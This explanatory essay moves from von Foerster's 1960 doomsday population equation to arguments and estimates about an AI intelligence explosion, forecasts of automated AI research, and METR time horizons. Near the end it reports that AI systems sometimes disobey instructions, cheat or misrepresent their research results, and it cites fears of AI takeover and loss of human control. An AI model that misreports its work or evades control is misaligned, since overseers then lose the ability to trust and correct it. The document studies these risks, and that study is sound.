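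The paper also gives the doubling time as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the years left until doomsday, which is 0.50 of the time left when k = 0.990. (The figure of 0.445 in the scanned text of the paper does not follow from the equation.) In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years. With eighteen months left, it would take nine months, the length of a pregnancy, so every woman and girl alive would have to bear twins at once. The formula was therefore bound to fail by May 2025, whatever happened to food or land. On the day before doomsday, it gives about 60 trillion people, with a little over two square metres of land each. The paper concluded that our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

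### The formula against the counts

The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960. The table compares the formula's values for later years with actual counts. The 1968 count comes from Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), the 2020 count from The Irish Times' *Reducing world population may be a bad idea*, and the other three from Muir (2024), a commentary in *Occasional Paper* on United Nations projections.

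| Year | Formula | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

For about thirty years, the formula's predictions were too low. The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes him as writing that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s. A bibliography by the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby in *Papers on World Population* lists his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

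By then the mechanism had been failing for more than two decades. The formula requires the growth rate to rise for ever, but IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports that the rate peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year, and then began to fall. The formula called for only about 1.6% in 1963 and would not have reached 2.3% until about 1984, so the real population had moved ahead of the curve. That lead hid the change until around 1993, when the curve overtook it. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

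No population can be infinite, so a formula that gives an infinite population at some date must fail by that date. A good fit to past data does not show when it will fail. In this case, the growth rate began to fall 63 years before the singularity, and anyone who judged the formula by how well it matched the total population would have trusted it for thirty years too long.

### Why the curve broke

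The trend had also changed before. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) fitted newer data that go back to 10,000 BCE. Hyperbolic growth with k = 1 makes 1/N fall in a straight line towards zero. He found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and it points to a singularity in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve that would reach infinity in 3130.

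This undermines one of the paper's most impressive claims. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, as if the evidence had been converging on one date for a millennium. On Yakovenko's figures, a mathematician who fitted the data in 1690 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Birchenall gives an example of an error in the other direction, in which an observer in 200 BCE extends the Neolithic trend and expects the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

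Yakovenko attributes the faster growth after 1700 to coal and oil. He argues that growth later slowed because its time scale had shrunk from thousands of years to about 64, roughly a human lifespan, and could not shrink much further. This is a reason to expect some limit, but it does not explain why couples had fewer children. He then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a steep fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The 8.3 billion people reported for 2026 already exceed his peak, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits three centuries of data, but a good fit does not guarantee his forecast any more than it did the one made in 1960.

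ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science*, a Czech public-television report, lists more ordinary reasons for the slowdown: family planning, women's education, better contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and the fall in child deaths, which meant parents no longer needed to have many children to be sure some would survive.

### False prophecy, heeded warning or joke

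The press revived the paper in the weeks before the date, mostly as a curiosity. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) noted that the prediction was going viral and that nobody now took it as a literal forecast of extinction. Popular Science, in an article about hyperbolic growth, connected the renewed talk of doomsday with "hyperbolic anxieties" about AI, meaning exaggerated ones.

In their subtitle, von Foerster and colleagues said that the population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Growth did not continue that way, so an uneventful Friday would not refute the claim. They replied to critics in 1962 with an article called "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows from an assumption, while a forecast adds that the assumption will hold. But they also wrote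 in the original paper that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which in any ordinary reading is a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also forecast that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, which has held up much better than its population forecast. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. According to Reason, the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished instead fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

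There is plenty of evidence that the date was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and although 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, it makes no sense to name a day when the margin of error is five and a half years. The paper also runs its formula backwards to find the first human being, "Adam", and places him 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. It mentions a proposal to send surplus people into space and adds that they unfortunately could not have a re-entry permit. Within weeks, Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

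The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria. He also reports that humanity was originally going to "choke" to death, before von Foerster and his coauthors settled on the funnier squeezing. The deadpan tone fooled von Foerster too. He wrote a withering reply to a letter about the paper that *Science* had sent him, then learned that the letter was a joke. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a reprint of another essay by MacEachern, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually without irony.

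Von Foerster and his co-authors seem to have meant their remedy seriously. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and calculated that this required cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. They left open how to do it and listed other people's suggestions, such as heavy taxes on larger families. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls that he wanted people to act before the planet's limits checked population growth. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) adds that von Foerster also meant to show how hopeless it is to predict a self-regulating system from a fixed model. A letter in the archive suggests what kind of action von Foerster favoured. A pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote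 to him in 1960 that women with a real choice would soon solve the problem themselves, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, almost exactly the cut the paper proposed. The decline does not show that anyone heeded the paper. The growth rate peaked only three years after publication, far too soon for an article in *Science* to have changed family life around the world, and the usual explanations for smaller families don't depend on it. Some governments did respond to the general fear of overpopulation, China most harshly with its one-child policy, but nobody has traced that to von Foerster's equation. Halving the birth rate also did not hold the population steady, as the paper had calculated it would. Births still outnumber deaths because people now live longer and the death rate has fallen as well, from 12 per thousand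 in 1968 to 8 in 2023 by Reason's figures.

The date and the squeezing were jokes, but the fit and the appeal were serious. This mixture made the paper famous, and it also let readers repeat the date without the condition attached to it.

### From people to ideas and back

In the feedback loop behind the formula, people's ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Economies worked roughly this way for most of history. When a region learned to grow more food, its population rose until the average person was about as poor as before, and some of the additional people would invent things.

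Two changes broke the circle. Output in the industrial countries began to grow faster than people can have children, and part of the gain went into higher incomes. Later, couples chose to have fewer children than they could feed. Wealth now went into machines instead of supporting more people, and a machine such as a tractor can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent better machines. The world economy seems to have followed the same path as the population. Its doubling time shrank, with interruptions, for most of recorded history and stopped shrinking around 1960, although the figures for the distant past are little better than guesses.

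AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems can do research, money buys computers, the computers run more AI researchers, and their inventions earn money for more computers. The systems would not have to be much smarter than people, as long as money could buy more of them. The result would still depend on how much each additional round of research yields and how long each new generation of AI takes to build.

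Birchenall is more cautious. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, an Italian newspaper report on his essay, he wants AI forecasters to remember the population curve, because rapid progress can be real without leading to growth that accelerates for ever. This is a good objection to dating the singularity by extending a line on a graph. It is weaker against an argument from a mechanism, but von Foerster also had a fairly good mechanism. It failed at the step from wealth to children, which depended on what parents wanted. The AI version would require companies and governments to keep spending wealth on computers, and the computers to keep producing ideas.

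## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The feedback loop AI researchers now discuss most is shorter than von Foerster's. Better software lets the same computers run more or smarter AI systems that do research, and those systems improve the software again. Each round could take less time than the last, or improvements could become so hard to find that the process stalls. Philosophers first argued about this in general terms, and economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure it.

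### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good needed only a few sentences to make the case for an intelligence explosion. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
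4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implied that each machine would design a better one. This step most needs support, because a machine might be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good also compared the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people work on today's leading AI models. This problem is easier to answer, because a company could run many copies of the machine if it were software.

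The philosopher David Chalmers tightened the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
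3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their abilities to build the next system, such as a war or a decision not to build it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

Whether machines can reach human level depends partly on what brains do, which is a separate dispute. Chalmers based the step from human-level AI to AI+, or AI beyond human level, on the method that produced the human-level AI. If engineers can extend that method, for example by training a larger model, it will take them past human level.

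To get from AI+ to AI++, he needed to assume that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond where they started. In both cases each machine builds a more intelligent successor, so self-improvement alone is not enough to produce an explosion.

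### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that Chalmers has not justified his assumption about growth. He makes the same criticism of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides any singularity claim into a quantity, a period of accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Thorstad focuses on general intelligence and disputes the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human.

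One of his objections is that ideas get harder to find. The evidence is strong enough that people who take an explosion seriously also accept this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

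They reply that the number of researchers would also grow. A more efficient AI model lets the same computers run more AI researchers, whereas a better crop variety does not add plant scientists. Thorstad's objection is therefore correct but not decisive. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research or the workforce grows faster, which people can try to measure.

Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks will slow the process. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks instantly and the other 5% still need people. If people spend all their time on that 5%, those tasks get twenty times as much human effort as before, so progress can become at most twenty times faster. The limit disappears only if AI takes over the last 5% as well. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but they admit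 that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will matter.

His objection about physical limits applies to every growth process, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. The important question is how far away the limits are. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, whereas a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. On those figures, AI training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They then guessed at the further gains possible from better data and learning methods, and arrived at a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible efficiency gains. They describe this range as a massive uncertainty.

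Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might run into the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data long before it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they don't show that AI would stop near the human level.

### When each doubling comes faster than the last

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a simple model to show how a growing workforce speeds up research while growing difficulty slows it down. In their model, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two AI researchers.

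Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows down because the difficulty triples each time while the workforce only doubles. Now suppose the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that four and a half. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Counting the first, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the workforce in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

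Eth and Davidson express this balance with the returns to research, r, the number of times AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 41% better if r is 0.5.

The threshold follows in a few lines. Let S be the quality of the software and E the total research effort so far. By the definition of r,

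S is proportional to E^r, so E is proportional to S^(1/r).

Each time S doubles, E must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the effort that goes into each doubling is 2^(1/r) times the effort that went into the one before. With research fully automated and the number of computers fixed, the workforce is proportional to S, so it is twice as large for each new doubling. Dividing the effort by the workforce gives the time:

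time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the ratio is 1, and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down.

A modest difference in r greatly changes how long improvement takes. If the first doubling takes six months and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 38 months. If r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and ten take about 27 years.

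The formula exaggerates this contrast because it assumes that a thousand researchers working at once achieve a thousand times as much as one. In reality, they duplicate one another's work and compete for computers to run their experiments. Davidson and Houlden correct for this by multiplying the exponent (1/r − 1) by a factor that is 0.3 under their median assumptions. Progress still speeds up or slows down depending on r, but more gently in both cases. The table shows how long ten doublings take with and without the correction, if the first takes six months.

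| r | Without crowding | With crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 9,000 years | about 30 years |
| 0.7 | 27 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 52 months |
| 3.6 | 15 months | 33 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on an analysis of image recognition by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its median estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work suggested a value at least as high for language models. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under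 fixed constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson consider these estimates less relevant to the most advanced AI.

Four of the five central values are above 1, but the range for image recognition includes values above and below 1. The number of researchers is also a rough measure of effort, because a field may attract better or worse people as it grows.

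Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements developers make after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of computers for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because some past discoveries worked only on ever larger machines. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they assume returns will worsen by 2030.

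Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they affect the result more than the data do. Without the first, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden then allow for values three times higher or lower than 1.2, which gives the range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate reflects this uncertainty and is not a separate finding, since spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives a figure close to it.

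Chan and colleagues use a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a slowdown. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the central values and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

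That calculation also depends on how well researchers work in parallel. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures and estimate that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times faster. Economists usually assume that doing so at most doubles the speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that it raises the speed by only about a quarter if the number of computers is fixed. With their figure and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years.

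These papers are not fully independent, because Davidson is an author of three of them and Eth of two. The evidence favours a value of r somewhat above 1, but it comes from a few fields and rests on crude measures of effort.

### Computing power, experiments and retraining

The past data also come from a period when AI companies were buying far more computers each year. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the added computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. If the supply of computers stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest.

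Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. An automated laboratory might have millions of AI researchers waiting to use the same machines. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, though small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results very well, and better researchers might find ways to learn more from them.

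AI researchers' estimates suggest that a shortage of computing power is a real but limited obstacle. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for *AI 2027* in which researchers guessed that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. They also cite a survey that asked five researchers to imagine everyone in their laboratory replaced by thirty AI copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. That would be 900 times as much thinking, but the researchers estimated that AI progress would accelerate only twofold to twentyfold. Five people's guesses are weak evidence, though none of them expected the extra thinking alone to produce anything close to a 900-fold gain.

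Developers must also train each new model, and a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion without preventing it. If training became thirty times more efficient, for example, a developer could use part of the gain to cut the next run to a third of its length and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. The developer could also keep improving an existing model, which is quicker than training a new one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

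Davidson and Houlden combined their guesses about all this in a simulation. It gives about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth will. They think thirty years' worth would require a fundamentally new kind of AI. The simulation assumes that the company never pauses for safety checks or to let people catch up, which makes the projected progress faster, and that nobody adds computers, which makes it slower. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

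### Why infinite growth needs a loop that takes no time

In the example with r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 55 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity, as von Foerster's does in November 2026. Ord shows that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that every small improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems first have to design, train, test and deploy each new system. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time.

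If each round of self-improvement takes three months, twenty rounds fit into five years. Each round can multiply the system's ability by more than the last, and its ability will soon be enormous, but it will still be finite after twenty rounds. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even one second.

For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time must approach zero quickly. If the turns take a year, then half a year, then a quarter, and so on, halving each time, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, the total time grows without limit, even though each turn is shorter than the last. Ord proves that growth becomes singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains from all the turns together have no upper limit.

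The size of each gain matters surprisingly little. If the nth turn takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies ability by a huge and growing factor. But a singularity does occur if the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, even if each turn adds less ability than the one before, as long as the total added has no upper limit.

The distinction is easy to miss because people usually talk about doubling times, which can shrink towards zero even if each turn of the loop takes as long as ever. If each turn takes three months and successive gains are twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold, the average doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks, but the laboratory still produces four new systems a year.

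Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can approach zero. AI could redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but the model itself would stay the same, and such improvements would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He considers it more plausible that AI progress will speed up as machines replace people in AI development, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time cannot get any shorter, and level off when improvements run out.

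His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising in this way, it would stay finite at every date, though many people would conclude that it was heading for a singularity. A few years of acceleration or slowdown cannot show what the curve will do later.

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the measure. The same improvement in chess programs is linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating system, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that machines will become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent has no clear meaning until someone names the scale. This equally weakens the claim that Thorstad attacks and any assurance that intelligence grows too slowly for an explosion.

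### A large jump without a singularity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity such as intelligence to become infinite. The main worry is a jump large enough to overwhelm people's ability to respond, so disproving an infinite explosion does not address it.

In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad objects to this kind of move, in which people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. His complaint is fair when they defend the weak version but still draw conclusions that need the strong one. For instance, a tenfold acceleration of AI research does not by itself support the claim that a machine will soon be as far above people as people are above mice.

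But the weaker claim deserves a separate answer. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

Ord's own example is a constant tenfold acceleration, which would not create a singularity and would leave progress exponential if it was exponential before. It would bring a decade of AI progress every year. A company three months behind its rival would be behind by what now takes two and a half years, so the leader could gain a decisive advantage. Each new model would differ more from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Safety research would have to speed up just as much to keep pace,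 but some of it depends on people taking time to think.

Even a process that is slowing down could be fast for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, with the next four taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in less than a year, which they think is roughly the current yearly rate of progress from software, hardware and spending combined. Even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, this would still be a dangerous year, because the systems would already be able to do all AI research when it began.

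Faster AI research would not speed up everything else to the same degree. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might do little to advance technology as a whole for some time, because scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation are slow. They also point out that such delays can hold back defences more than threats. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

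### The evidence from 2026

All these calculations start from the point at which AI can do all of AI research, so the current level of automation matters as much as r. Anthropic reports that AI wrote only a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. On the company's own index, the share of its AI research that Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement would affect the result.

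Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. Code is only one part of research, and AI may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The index is closer to what matters. If a share of 26% means that AI has taken over tasks that used to fill 26% of the researchers' time, and they put all the time they save into the rest of the work, they finish in 74% of the time. Research then becomes only about 1.35 times faster. The true acceleration could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller if people spend much of their time checking the results.

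Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. An automated system also generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. But they also report that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work. OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These failures matter for the loop because a research system that misreports its results could mislead the people or machines that build its successor.

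*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on whether the loop can already sustain itself. It examines when AI systems will be good enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more human labour or computing power from outside. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains from automation have not reached that level, but newer systems are probably getting close. So although AI companies are speeding up their research with AI, they still depend on hiring people and buying computers to keep up the pace.

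Chan and colleagues conclude that "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. This is a measured and fairly modest claim, since the same evidence is also consistent with a process that stalls. They argue for urgent preparation because the stakes are high and governments would have little time to act once an explosion began. Three of them hold positions at companies trying to automate AI research, which gives them access to information that outsiders lack and an interest in how governments respond.

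Outsiders cannot settle the question with what the companies now publish. To estimate r better, they would need figures on how each company divides its research spending among people, computers for experiments and computers that run AI researchers. Some companies voluntarily publish some of these figures, but they don't measure the same things. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Ord suggests that the leading laboratories should also have to disclose their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

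## How soon: forecasts and their record

People call an event imminent when they think it will probably happen soon, but the claim is vague until they say how likely and how soon. A complete forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible dates and "never". In the example below, an invented forecaster at the end of 2026 estimates when AI will be able to do all AI research.

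| Period | Chance in this period | Chance by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 18% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 6% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 53% |
| 2032–2040 | 22% | 75% |
| 2041–2100 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that she thinks AI could take over its own research by the end of 2027, or that she sees a one in four chance that this won't happen before 2041. Her most likely year is 2028, but she gives it only an 18% chance. Her median, the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2031.

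In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's authors, says that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Few people who repeated the title mentioned these qualifications.

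### What the dates refer to

Forecasters also predict different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's view that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

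Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. He argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, which current systems already do well. He doesn't expect such a model sooner because he thinks some of the work needs a creativity that AI has not yet clearly shown.

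Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as aiming for a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This date is OpenAI's target and has no probability attached, though the company announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier target of building an AI "research intern".

The Metaculus dates are its users' forecasts from July 2026. A "weakly general AI" has to pass a set of language, exam and video-game tests. The "first general AI system" must also, among other things, control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. For its question, AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical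 occupation.

| Who | Event | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Forecast, if no large deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 | Forecast |
| Clark | A leading model trains its successor alone | 60% by end of 2028 | Forecast |
| OpenAI | Fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
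| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Crowd forecast |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | Crowd forecast |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90% of professionals in each occupation | 2047 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts | Same | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates show how much a definition can matter, because crowds of similar size on the same site put the harder event four years later. But definitions cannot explain the gap of more than twenty years between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel. The project gives AI a good chance of outperforming top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the panel's median date for AI outperforming nine professionals out of ten, which is no harder, is 2050. The panel answered half a year earlier, and its question also required most panellists to agree that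 such AI existed, which could add some delay. Most of the gap must still come from disagreement about what will happen.

The panel was more cautious than its median date of 2050 suggests. That date assumes the event will happen before 2100, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, so the overall median falls some time later.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of a government being overthrown. The magazine calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

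In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes other dates, including when people can no longer change the outcome, when an AI takeover becomes visible, and when everyone is dead. He quotes Eli Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use phrases like this to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder.

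### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of short timelines have relied on a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes, so a twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person twelve hours, however long the model works on them.

Ordinary tests quickly become too easy for new models, and scores on one test cannot be compared with scores on another. METR dealt with this by putting several tests on a single scale of human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes tasks ranging from single steps that take seconds to research problems on which experts make progress in eight hours. METR times people on the tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks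 get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, the model succeeds at half of the twelve-hour tasks, 80% of the three-hour tasks and 20% of those that take 48 hours.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from about 5 to 66 hours, because finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that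 METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

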